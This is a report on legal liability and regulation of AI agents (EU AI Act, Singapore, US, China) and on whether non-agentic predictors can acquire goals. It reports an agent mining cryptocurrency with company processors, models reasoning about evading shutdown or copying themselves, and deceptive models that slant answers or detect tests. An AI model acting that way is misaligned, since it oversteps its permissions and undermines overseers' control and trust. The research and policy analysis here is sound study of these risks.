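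| Efficacy | 4 | 3 | The car needs extensive safety measures and an impact assessment, because its mistakes can injure people. |
| Goal complexity | 4 | 4 | Comparing outputs with instructions is not enough to test either system. |
| Generality | 2 | 3 | Traffic regulators can set most of the car's rules. Claude needs rules that work across many fields. |

A regulator who looked only at autonomy would miss other differences between agents. AlphaGo has the same autonomy grade as Claude but can only play the board game Go. An agent's profile can also change quickly, for instance when a deployer gives Claude access to a bank account, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest regularly reassessing agents in the setting where they are used.

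The efficacy scale has a gap, however. It distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which a person has to act on the system's output before it affects the world. An agent that buys a plane ticket online fits none of these, because the purchase is real, nobody has to act on the agent's output, and the agent handles no physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude mainly in the mediated category but note that it can also affect the world more directly through software. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also worked entirely through software. Applying the scale as written could result in too few duties for the kind of agent that most companies now sell.

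### Who pays for the plane ticket

Suppose an agent buys an $1,800 plane ticket to Japan for a user who says she asked for cake ingredients. The deployer blames the model and says its own terms of service make users responsible for all purchases. The developer says it supplied a general-purpose model, not a shopping assistant. All three might add that the agent acted on its own.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reject the excuse that the agent acted on its own. Courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds, and hold employers responsible for what their employees do. In the same way, a court could attribute the purchase to a person or company without treating the agent as a legal person. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional, which Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) summarise in *When Your AI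 Agent Acts on Its Own*:

- how far the agent went beyond what a person told it to do
- how persistently it pursued its goal
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how well anyone can explain its behaviour
- the setting in which it was operating

A flight to Japan is very different from a shopping list, so the first factor would count heavily. California already bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Somebody must therefore answer for the purchase, but the developer, deployer and user can still blame each other.

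Kolt's test helps choose among them. It places liability on those who were best able to prevent the harm and have the resources to repair it. Here that is mainly the deployer, which could have required approval for any purchase over $100. The developer might share liability if its own tests had shown that the model made such mistakes. The user knew least about the agent's weaknesses. However, the test could make the richest company pay even when it played only a small part in the harm.

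Product liability law might lead to a similar result. The user could argue that an agent able to buy plane tickets without approval has a defective design, an argument that Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts will be made in court. Judges would then ask whether a safer design was feasible, and one with a confirmation prompt plainly is. In the United States, however, such claims mostly concern injuries and damaged property, so a court might reject one about lost money alone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) mentions another route, unjust enrichment, in which a court makes a company give up profits it earned unfairly at someone else's expense. The user could recover any commission the deployer made on the ticket this way, but not the $1,800 that went to the airline.

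A negligence claim depends on what each party could have foreseen. This tends to protect users, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out. The protection should shrink as the risks become better known, and companies may already have lost it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents have put deployers on notice that agents can exceed their instructions. A responsible director therefore couldn't approve an agent without limiting its authority and keeping a way to revoke that authority.

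*Operational Agency* (2026) considers cases where an agent passes a job to a helper that the developer's design hides from the user. It argues that the developer cannot then defend itself by saying the user should have been watching, because her failure to step in was a foreseeable result of that design.

*Acting with AI* (2026) sets out a "reasonable agent" standard, which is probably the most practical new proposal of that year. The test is whether the developer built in specific features that keep a person in control. For an agent that spends money, these include a spending cap, a preview of each action and an explicit approval step. The company that controls the agent's records would also have to preserve tamper-evident logs of prompts, approvals and permissions. If the assistant had none of these features when it bought the ticket, the user would have a strong claim against the company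 that left them out.

Under the proposal, turning the approvals off can increase the user's share of the fault if her choice was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. Suppose she had allowed the agent to make purchases under $50 without asking. That permission doesn't cover an $1,800 ticket, so she should recover the full amount. If she had read a clear warning and then allowed travel purchases of up to $2,000, a court might assign her 40% of the fault, and she would recover $1,080.

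This standard specifies in advance what companies should build, much more clearly than Kolt's test or the five factors do, and courts can use the logs as evidence. Its weak point is the approval step, because someone who approves 30 purchases a week may approve a plane ticket without reading the details. Shavit and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 and suggested a minimum review time as one possible remedy. If courts treated every click as informed consent, companies could use the approval prompts to pass their losses on to users.

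Few people would go to court over $1,800 in any case. A regulator could act on behalf of many users at once. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would give the Federal Trade Commission that role. Providers of shopping agents would have to register, follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing and keep auditable records, and they could face penalties for each user affected. But as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when a registered agent exceeds its authority. The rules on unauthorised card payments are only a partial model, because the agent, unlike a thief, had this user's permission to use her card.

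## Government frameworks and laws that apply to agents

The AI AGENT Act is only a bill, but governments have adopted other measures that apply to agents. The European Union's AI Act is the most important measure that carries fines. Singapore has published detailed advice for companies, the United States is working on technical standards, and China has issued a policy document that promotes agents and warns about them.

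### Singapore's advice to deployers

Singapore launched a framework for agents at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, it is the first comprehensive guide in the world to help businesses deploy agents responsibly. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), wrote it and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. It has four dimensions:

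1. **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The deployer first decides whether a task suits an agent at all, considering how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it and what sensitive data the agent could reach. It then gives the agent only the tools and permissions the task needs. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and users shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves.
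2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** The deployer settles who is responsible for what, both among its own teams and in its contracts with suppliers. A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data. The deployer should also keep an eye on the approvers, because someone who almost never rejects a request, or answers very quickly, may have stopped reading.
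3. **Implement technical controls and processes.** The deployer tests whether the agent uses the right tools and follows company rules, then releases it gradually and monitors it. IMDA prefers fixed controls to written instructions, since blocking a tool is more reliable than telling the agent not to use it.
4. **Enable end-user responsibility.** Users should know what the agent can do and what data it can see. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly so that they keep the skills to do the job themselves.

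One case in the May update comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that replaced its own system for IT requests with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether it could reverse the mistake and whether a person could realistically review every step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were rated low-risk. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. Dayos doesn't let the agent handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

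The case shows that a company can apply IMDA's advice without giving up most of the benefit, since Dayos says it saves $121,000 a year in licence costs. The case doesn't include error rates, so it is weaker evidence that the advice prevents accidents. Dayos also treats every low-risk action as reversible, which is debatable. If the agent reset a password for an impostor, the company could lock the account again, but by then the impostor might have copied everything in it.

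IMDA's framework is not binding, according to the law blog Inside Privacy, so nobody inspects companies for compliance and ignoring it carries no penalty of its own. Singapore also has no legislation specifically on the use of AI, according to Mondaq. But organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law points out. If an agent leaked customers' records, for example, its deployer would have to answer for the leak under ordinary data protection law, even if it had followed the framework.

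### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, before agents were in wide use, and the Act has no separate category for them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls these views preliminary. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not cover agents' autonomous actions.

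*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system covers most agents. This seems right, because the definition includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. Working out which duties apply to a given agent is harder. The Act calls developers "providers", and a provider that trains a model has different duties from one that builds an agent around it.

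The EU changed several of the deadlines in July 2026 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main duties now apply as follows:

| Duty | Who must meet it | Applies from | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people | Developers and deployers | February 2025 | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
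| Assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | AI Office |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Developers of systems that interact with people | August 2026 | National authorities or the AI Office |
| Avoid generating sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material | Developers and deployers | 2 December 2026 | National authorities or the AI Office |
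| Manage risks and make human oversight possible in high-risk systems | Mainly developers, with lighter duties for deployers | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | National authorities or the AI Office |

In December 2026, the high-risk rules are the main part of the EU AI Act that does not yet apply. The EU postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities.

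Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover, as the IT company Sage IT notes in its guide to the Act. Most other breaches carry up to €15 million or 3%. Authorities can also order a company to correct a system or take it off the market. People harmed by an agent can complain to a national authority, but the Act gives them no right to sue, so they would have to rely on other laws.

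#### Duties for models

Developers of the most capable models have to consider what those models could do as agents. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model belongs in this class. A voluntary code of practice spells out the duties, and developers who sign it must assess four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also test models in realistic setups, including with tools and scaffolds, because a model that seems harmless when it answers single questions may behave differently over a long task.

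By the time Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 developers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had refused, but it still has to meet the legal duties some other way. The code lists safeguards specifically for agents, such as methods of identifying them and tools for monitoring incidents. Developers judge which of these are suitable, so they can sign the code without adopting agent identifiers.

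#### Duties for high-risk systems

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended use. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, while one that books flights normally would not. A general-purpose agent that can do both is therefore hard to classify.

In May 2026, after missing a February deadline, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk, Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its developer clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer isn't enough if the rest of the material suggests that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Narrower systems can also be hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively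 classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses.

The postponed rules also exempt most systems already on sale when the rules take effect, until the developer significantly changes the design. Agents change constantly, and it isn't obvious which changes count as significant. Swapping in a new model probably would count, but a deployer might alter an agent's behaviour just as much by connecting it to a new database.

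Some of the high-risk duties fit agents poorly. One requires developers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which makes sense for a program that reads X-rays. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast such a program with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where people may reasonably disagree about the right decision.

An average score can also hide very uneven performance. When Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, it found drinks that employees wanted but repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

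The oversight rules have a more serious gap. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand and override them, and stop them in a safe state, but an agent halfway through a series of bank transfers may have no safe state. Developers can also leave some oversight measures to the deployer, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to implement them. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, follow its instructions for use and suspend it if serious risks arise. These duties are much less specific than IMDA's voluntary advice about approvals.

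*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) goes further, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises developers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Developers would struggle to keep this inventory up to date without good activity logs, so complying with this part of the law depends on the visibility measures described earlier.

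### When several companies supply the parts

Suppose a hotel chain uses an agent to shortlist job applicants. An AI company trained the model, a software firm built the agent, and a data company supplies a tool that looks up work histories. The tool has no records from before 2005. The model treats the blanks as unemployment, and the agent turns down many older applicants.

None of the four companies could easily have spotted this. The AI company never saw the tool, and the data company may not know that anyone uses its records for hiring. The software firm can't see how the model interprets a blank, and the hotel chain sees only a list of names. Developers must report serious incidents if they can establish a causal link to their system, but here they would first have to combine information from several companies. The Act requires model developers to give information to the companies that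 build on their models, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider those disclosures insufficient for the oversight that agents need.

The July amendment deals with part of the problem. Suppose the software firm had sold its agent as a general office assistant, and the hotel chain adapted it for hiring. The hotel chain would then take on the duties of a high-risk system's developer. The software firm would have to help by providing technical documentation, explaining the agent's known failures and giving access for testing, and it could be fined if it refused. For a hiring agent, these duties begin in December 2027, along with the rest of the high-risk rules.

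However, the software firm has no duty to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. The hotel chain would then have all the developer's duties and no right to the information it needs to meet them. This is fair to a supplier whose genuine warning was ignored, but it also gives every supplier a reason to include the warning, even if it expects customers to ignore it.

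Enforcement would be split too. The AI Office would supervise the company that trained the model, while national authorities would supervise the software firm and the hotel chain. If one company had built the model and the agent, the AI Office would generally supervise both.

The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and only some of them work on enforcing the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, whereas METR, which tests AI agents, pays $200,000 to $340,000. The July amendment calls for the Commission to give the office adequate resources, but only in its introductory text, which is not binding.

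### Standards and access to models in the United States

NIST began its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026. The agency produces guidelines to inform standards that industry will write, supports open protocols for communication between agents, and researches agent identity and security. It wants people to adopt agents with confidence and to secure American dominance in the technology. The guidelines are voluntary, and NIST doesn't check whether companies follow them.

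Federal arrangements for examining models before release do little to fill this gap. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice.

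As publicly described, the arrangements concern models and place no duties on companies that build or run agents based on them. The government might still test how a model behaves with tools and a scaffold, but outsiders can't tell because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

California and New York have gone further by passing binding laws on advanced AI, both aimed at large developers. Targeting developers by size avoids the EU's difficulty of predicting what each system will be used for, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it may miss a highly capable agent from a small company.

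### China's policy on agents

China issued its first policy framework for agents on 8 May 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the economic planning commission and the industry ministry published it jointly, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) explains the framework's purpose. It lists privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as the main risks, and calls for safety measures throughout development, deployment and marketing.

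They also want many more agents. The document helps carry out a national plan for adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027. Officials responsible for both goals may find it hard to slow a popular product over a risk that has not yet caused damage.

Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers the framework a significant change because earlier Chinese rules focused mainly on generative AI, model registration, content and data. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, groups it with new measures on AI ethics and human-like AI, and sees a move from broad principles towards more detailed, risk-based rules.

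Chinese policy documents of this type usually direct ministries and local governments and don't set fines. A company whose agent leaked personal data would more likely face a penalty under China's existing data and cybersecurity laws, which the internet regulator helps enforce. The new document could still matter a great deal to companies because the three bodies that issued it have considerable power over them.

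### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

Critics of voluntary guidance say it works only for companies that already want to be careful. A deployer that finds approval steps too slow can remove them, and its customers may never know. Competitive pressure makes this more tempting.

Defenders reply that guidance can become binding in practice. The law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's standards for agents to influence purchasing requirements and the actions of supervisors. A bank could refuse to buy an agent unless the contract requires the seller to follow a particular standard, so a seller that didn't follow it would be in breach. Insurers could also charge more to cover agents that can make payments without approval, or refuse to cover them.

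Courts could also use guidance to decide what a reasonable company would have done, which lawyers call the standard of care. Suppose a company let an agent change its security settings without approval, and a thief used the opening to steal customers' data. The customers' lawyers could show the court IMDA's advice on approvals and point out that Dayos kept its agent away from such changes. The company wouldn't automatically lose, but it would have to explain why it had ignored well-known advice. Specific guidance is more useful for this purpose, and IMDA's is fairly specific about which actions need approval.

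The reply is most convincing for large, visible losses and for buyers with bargaining power. Someone shopping online can't negotiate the terms of the agent she uses, and her losses are rarely worth a lawsuit. Rejected job applicants may not even know that an agent was biased against them. Companies may also help write undemanding guidance and then cite it in court as proof that they were careful.

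Binding rules have some of the same weaknesses. Under the EU AI Act, most developers assess their own compliance. Industry supplies most members of the committee writing the technical standards. Those standards explain how to measure accuracy without specifying how accurate a system must be. Law is also slower to change. Singapore revised its framework within four months, whereas the EU had to pass a new regulation to move a deadline.

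The main advantage of binding law is that an authority can demand records, test a system and impose a fine without waiting for a victim to sue. That matters most for harms that victims can't easily see, like biased hiring. Legislation could sensibly require approvals, logs and incident reports, while guidance that officials can update quickly describes what good ones look like. The EU has something close to this for the most capable models, with legal duties and a code of practice. It has yet to do the same for the companies that deploy agents, although they decide what an agent may do without asking.

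## Would a non-agentic system stay non-agentic?

Scientist AI is only as safe as promised if a system built without goals stays without them. Such a system could become agentic in two ways, which require different evidence. Somebody could write a scaffold that turns the system's answers into actions. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls this explicit agency, because the goal is written in code that people can read. Implicit agency could also arise inside the model during training.

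### A loop that turns a predictor into an agent

The Predictor only returns probabilities, but a short piece of ordinary software can make an agent out of it:

1. Write down a goal.
2. List some possible actions.
3. For each action, ask the Predictor how likely the goal is if someone takes that action.
4. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
5. Add the result to the context and return to step 2, until the goal is reached.

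Suppose a landlord uses this loop to let a flat by 1 March. The Predictor gives a 55% chance of success if he cuts the rent by $50, 60% if he puts up better photographs, and 75% if he falsely tells every visitor that somebody else is about to sign. The loop therefore sends visitors the lie, even though the Predictor reported all three probabilities honestly.

The Predictor already had the intelligence. Step 4 gives it affordances, and how many depends on the software's connections to email, bank accounts and so on. Steps 1 and 4 together supply goal-directedness, since the whole system now favours letting the flat over leaving it empty. Step 5 adds a memory that lasts from one question to the next. An agent needs this memory to keep pursuing the same goal, and the Predictor lacks it by design.

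The list of actions in step 2 is optional. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that modelling language, modelling the world and choosing actions can all be treated as conditional prediction. They differ in what the model predicts and what context it gets. Asking what will happen to the flat produces a forecast, while asking what an experienced letting agent would do next produces a plan. A system that predicts skilled people very well therefore contains much of their skill, in a form that a scaffold can use.

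Bengio and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that "a user could, intentionally or inadvertently, transform the Scientist AI into an agent", and they describe much the same loop. They also accept that just asking for plans could bring back dangerous instrumental goals, because the plans most likely to succeed may resemble those a reward maximiser would choose, even though nobody has trained the system on rewards.

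### Readable agency and hidden agency

They reply that if a task needs agency, the agency is safer in code people can inspect than in a neural network's weights. An auditor of the landlord's software could read the goal, notice that nothing forbids lying, and add the guardrail's check for harm before step 4. Deleting the loop would also remove the agency, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning may keep goal-directed habits in its network after someone removes the scaffold. Keeping the agency in code is therefore an advantage, provided the Predictor has no goals of its own.

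But readable code doesn't make behaviour easy to foresee. The lie came from a fact about tenants that the Predictor happened to have learned, not from any of the five steps above, so an auditor who approved the code would still be relying on the guardrail to catch the lie.

Bengio and others proved in 2025 that a guard can bound the probability of harm by judging each action according to the most cautious of its plausible theories. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical essay on this work, points out that the bound doesn't apply if the true theory is missing from the set the system considers. To rule that out for a system with very broad uses, someone would have to check that its model of the world is adequate, which is a large part of the problem the guard was meant to solve.

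The 2026 design paper by Bengio and colleagues allows a scaffolded system to search a database or run a simulation only to improve its answer to the current question. If developers train a component to choose the tools, they must score it on how much it improves the Predictor's estimates, never on its effects in the world. The paper leaves the design of a full agent for later.

It also notes that the safety argument would no longer apply if developers trained the Predictor itself on how well the loop's actions turned out. The landlord's software would soon have a record of which messages filled flats, and training the Predictor further on the successful ones would be an obvious way to improve the software. That training would break consequence-invariance, and the agency would no longer be only in the readable code.

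### Non-agency as a promise about deployment

The same critical essay argues that Scientist AI's guarantee covers the predictor without a loop, and that keeping it that way is "a governance commitment, not a property of the artifact". No theorem about training can show that nobody will add a loop, which takes five lines of software. The same problem applies to the guardrail. The scaffold that withholds answers is separate from the network, so anyone with a copy of the network could run it without the scaffold.

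This seems right, and Bengio and colleagues largely agree. They say that technical measures alone can't deal with such misuse and that laws and treaties will be needed too.

The value of the promise depends mostly on who holds the network. If LawZero kept it on its own servers, an outsider would have to build the loop out of questions that the scaffold allows. The guardrail might stop someone planning an attack, but the landlord's questions would look like ordinary requests for housing forecasts. If LawZero published the network for anyone to download, users could leave the guardrail out.

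An ordinary language model is at least as easy to put in a loop, so none of this makes the Predictor worse than one. It is not yet known whether the Predictor makes a safer component. Researchers could test this by giving the same jobs to a guarded loop around a Predictor and to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, then comparing how often each breaks rules when both succeed equally often. If the Predictor version broke rules as often as the agent, putting the agency in readable code would not have made the system safer.

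A separate test is needed to find out whether anyone can enforce the promise that a system will stay non-agentic. In this test, outsiders try to build a working agent through the guarded service. If they succeed without the operator noticing, the system stays non-agentic only if users choose not to turn it into an agent. If capable testers repeatedly fail, that would show that an operator can keep the promise for a neural network it controls, though not for one that has been stolen or published.

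### Goals learned from human text

A model can also pick up goals without a scaffold. When a language model continues a text, it imitates the kind of writer the opening suggests, and that writer may have aims the text never mentions. If the text is the diary of an employee who is about to be dismissed, the model might continue it with pleading, bargaining or a threat, because people in that position write such things. Bengio and colleagues worry that developers can't anticipate every character a model might imitate, since users can supply any opening.

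LawZero holds that pretraining produces the beginnings of such goals and reinforcement learning strengthens them. It cites a case that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025, in which one of their AI agents opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The case shows that unwanted behaviour can appear outside staged experiments, but not which stage of training was responsible. LawZero acknowledges that most studies of such behaviour don't trace the cause.

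*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several things a pretrained model might be, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent trying to gain power. The paper focuses on the possibility that a pretrained model is a predictive model of the world, which works out what situation probably produced the text so far and what text would come next.

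A pure predictor of this kind gives its best prediction at each point and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect such models not to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve their predictions, "unless they are predicting an agent that would do that".

That exception matters when, for example, a user asks for the text of a brilliant research paper dated 2045. By then the most likely author may be an AI system, and if that system would hide something harmful in the paper, an accurate prediction would include it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes choosing the context so that the model predicts trustworthy humans. But a user can give the model only observations, such as a date and a byline, and these can't guarantee that a human wrote the paper because a byline can be false.

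Hubinger and colleagues still consider this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from language models. Prediction is a simple objective, so they think a network is more likely to learn it faithfully than to learn something that only looks similar in training. They don't treat this as a guarantee. If we know only that a model was trained to predict, we can't rule out any behavior in unfamiliar situations.

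Scientist AI is meant to avoid the problem of the dangerous author by estimating the probability that the method in the 2045 paper works, rather than writing the paper in the author's voice. This depends on contextualization, which means separating facts from claims and is still an unsolved problem.

### Safeguards against a hidden agent

Besides fixing the training data and giving the system no memory, the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues suggests several ways to keep an agent from emerging inside the model:

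- **Ask only consistent questions.** The probability of Y given X is P(X and Y) / P(X). If X is impossible, this is 0/0, and any answer satisfies the training objective. A hidden agent could then give whichever answer suited it.
- **Ask about a world in which the answer has no effect.** A user might ask how an election will turn out if the system's forecast is deleted unread. This removes self-fulfilling forecasts, but a hypothetical that contradicts the data brings back the 0/0 problem.
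- **Leave the AI out of the question.** Even without a memory, a system might work out its own situation from details in the wording.
- **Favour short theories.** Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its prior probability. A hidden agenda that took 10 bits would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. Planning a takeover would also use computing capacity that the network needs for accurate predictions.

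The hypothetical question helps prevent an honest system from influencing events by accident. It offers less protection against a network that already has a goal, which could ignore the hypothetical and slant its answer.

The argument from short theories has a different weakness. Any theory that explains human writing must already describe people who scheme and pursue goals, so adding a hidden agenda might take very few extra bits if that description can be reused. Bengio and colleagues expect a hidden agenda to need many more than 10 bits, but say this threat needs more research.

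Hubinger and colleagues rely on the simplicity of the prediction objective, while Bengio and colleagues rely on the simplicity of theories without hidden goals. Either argument could be right, but neither includes an estimate of how often a real network would turn out otherwise.

### Measuring goal-directedness

An agent that fails at a task may lack the skill or may not be making full use of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by testing a model's skills individually and predicting how well it would do if it used them fully. Their measure is:

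(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its skills − random score)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but every measurement is slightly off. Two blocks picked at random give a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 16.5 cm but builds a tower of 16.2 cm, it achieves 1.2 cm of a possible 1.5 cm gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.8.

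Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most scored below 1. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger job. Encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. The score covers only goals that a user gives a model, so a low score doesn't rule out goals that the model picked up in training. All eight were finished commercial models, so the results can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training.

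*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model is drawn to things it wasn't asked to seek. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in small mazes, some of which contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. This may be because keys are nearly always worth having in the games and stories people write about, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

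The researchers also trained small programs to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a rough map of the maze and some of the moves the model was about to make. Arghal and colleagues argue that studies of goals need such evidence as well as observations of behaviour, because a system with the wrong goals might behave well whenever that was useful to it.

### With and without reinforcement learning

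*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning under unusually controlled conditions. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on records of puzzle games, so they knew exactly how the imitated player behaved and what the best play would have been. In the games, a player could stick with a familiar move or act on evidence that it was time to switch.

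After pretraining, the models hedged between the two much as the player in the records had. Reinforcement learning then moved them towards the best strategy, so they switched more often where switching helped and less often where it didn't. But when the researchers made switching rare in the records, the models failed to discover it during reinforcement learning and switched even less. This fits LawZero's account of seeds and growth fairly well, since the rewards made the models follow the best strategy more consistently but worked on behaviour they had learned by imitation. Puzzle games can't show whether the same happens with a drive such as self-preservation.

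In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested for such drives directly. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of its training. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained reasoning about things like evading shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people.

| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning, out of 76 | Share |
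|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on which answers people or models prefer | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Between the first row and the last, the model stopped producing such reasoning on 13 tasks and started on 3. A larger, 32-billion-parameter version also went from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end. The final models did not score highest, which suggests that reinforcement learning does not always strengthen these drives.

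The result is narrow, though. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding, which is quite different from rewarding an agent for getting things done in the world. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at step 200, so the height of the peak is uncertain. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, so a model that had learned to reason at greater length might not have reached the objectionable part.

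The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of imitating human text. The earliest version had already learned from example answers, so its 25% can't be attributed to pretraining alone. The experiment does show that such reasoning was present before reinforcement learning began, and that some kinds of reinforcement learning can reduce it. Leaving out reinforcement learning is therefore not a reliable way to get a model without goals, and the case for Scientist AI rests heavily on contextualization preventing goals that plain text prediction does not prevent.

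To test this directly, researchers would train three models of the same size on the same documents. One would learn to continue text, another would do the same and then go through reinforcement learning on long tasks, and the third would be a contextualized Predictor. The researchers would then ask each model for forecasts on pairs of equally hard questions. Each pair would contain just one question on which a low estimate of risk would lead people to keep the system running.

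An honest system's mistakes shouldn't systematically favour its own survival. If the two text models estimated the risk as 5 percentage points lower on average when a low estimate favoured them, and the Predictor showed no such gap, that would be strong evidence that contextualization keeps learned drives out of the Predictor. If the Predictor did show a gap, and it persisted across training runs, that would refute the claim that the Predictor has no stake in the outcome.

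Finding no gap would be less conclusive, because a capable deceptive system might detect the test. Researchers would also have to look inside the Predictor for information about what it stood to gain. The Predictor would probably contain some, since it is supposed to be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. The decisive check would be to alter that information and see whether forecasts that shouldn't depend on it changed.

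## What would be lost without agents, and would developers hold back?

Even a Predictor that reliably stayed free of goals would have to compete with agents for users and money. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) predicts that such systems would lose. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI, which would show users the best action and leave them to take it. It argues that agents are more useful because they act, and more intelligent because they can choose what to compute and what to learn from.

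The second claim is more damaging to Scientist AI. If only the first were true, people who did without agents would lose speed and convenience, but if the second is also true, they would get worse answers as well.

### Why agents might win

Gwern first argues that customers want results. Someone who asks for driving directions wants to be at her destination, and would happily skip the driving. Keeping a person involved also limits how fast a job can go, which is an example of Amdahl's law. Suppose a report takes 10 hours to produce, one of which is a manager's review, and an AI system does the other nine hours' work 100 times faster. The report now takes about 65 minutes, but would take only about five without the review. A firm therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI gets better.

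At some point the person may stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a misclick.

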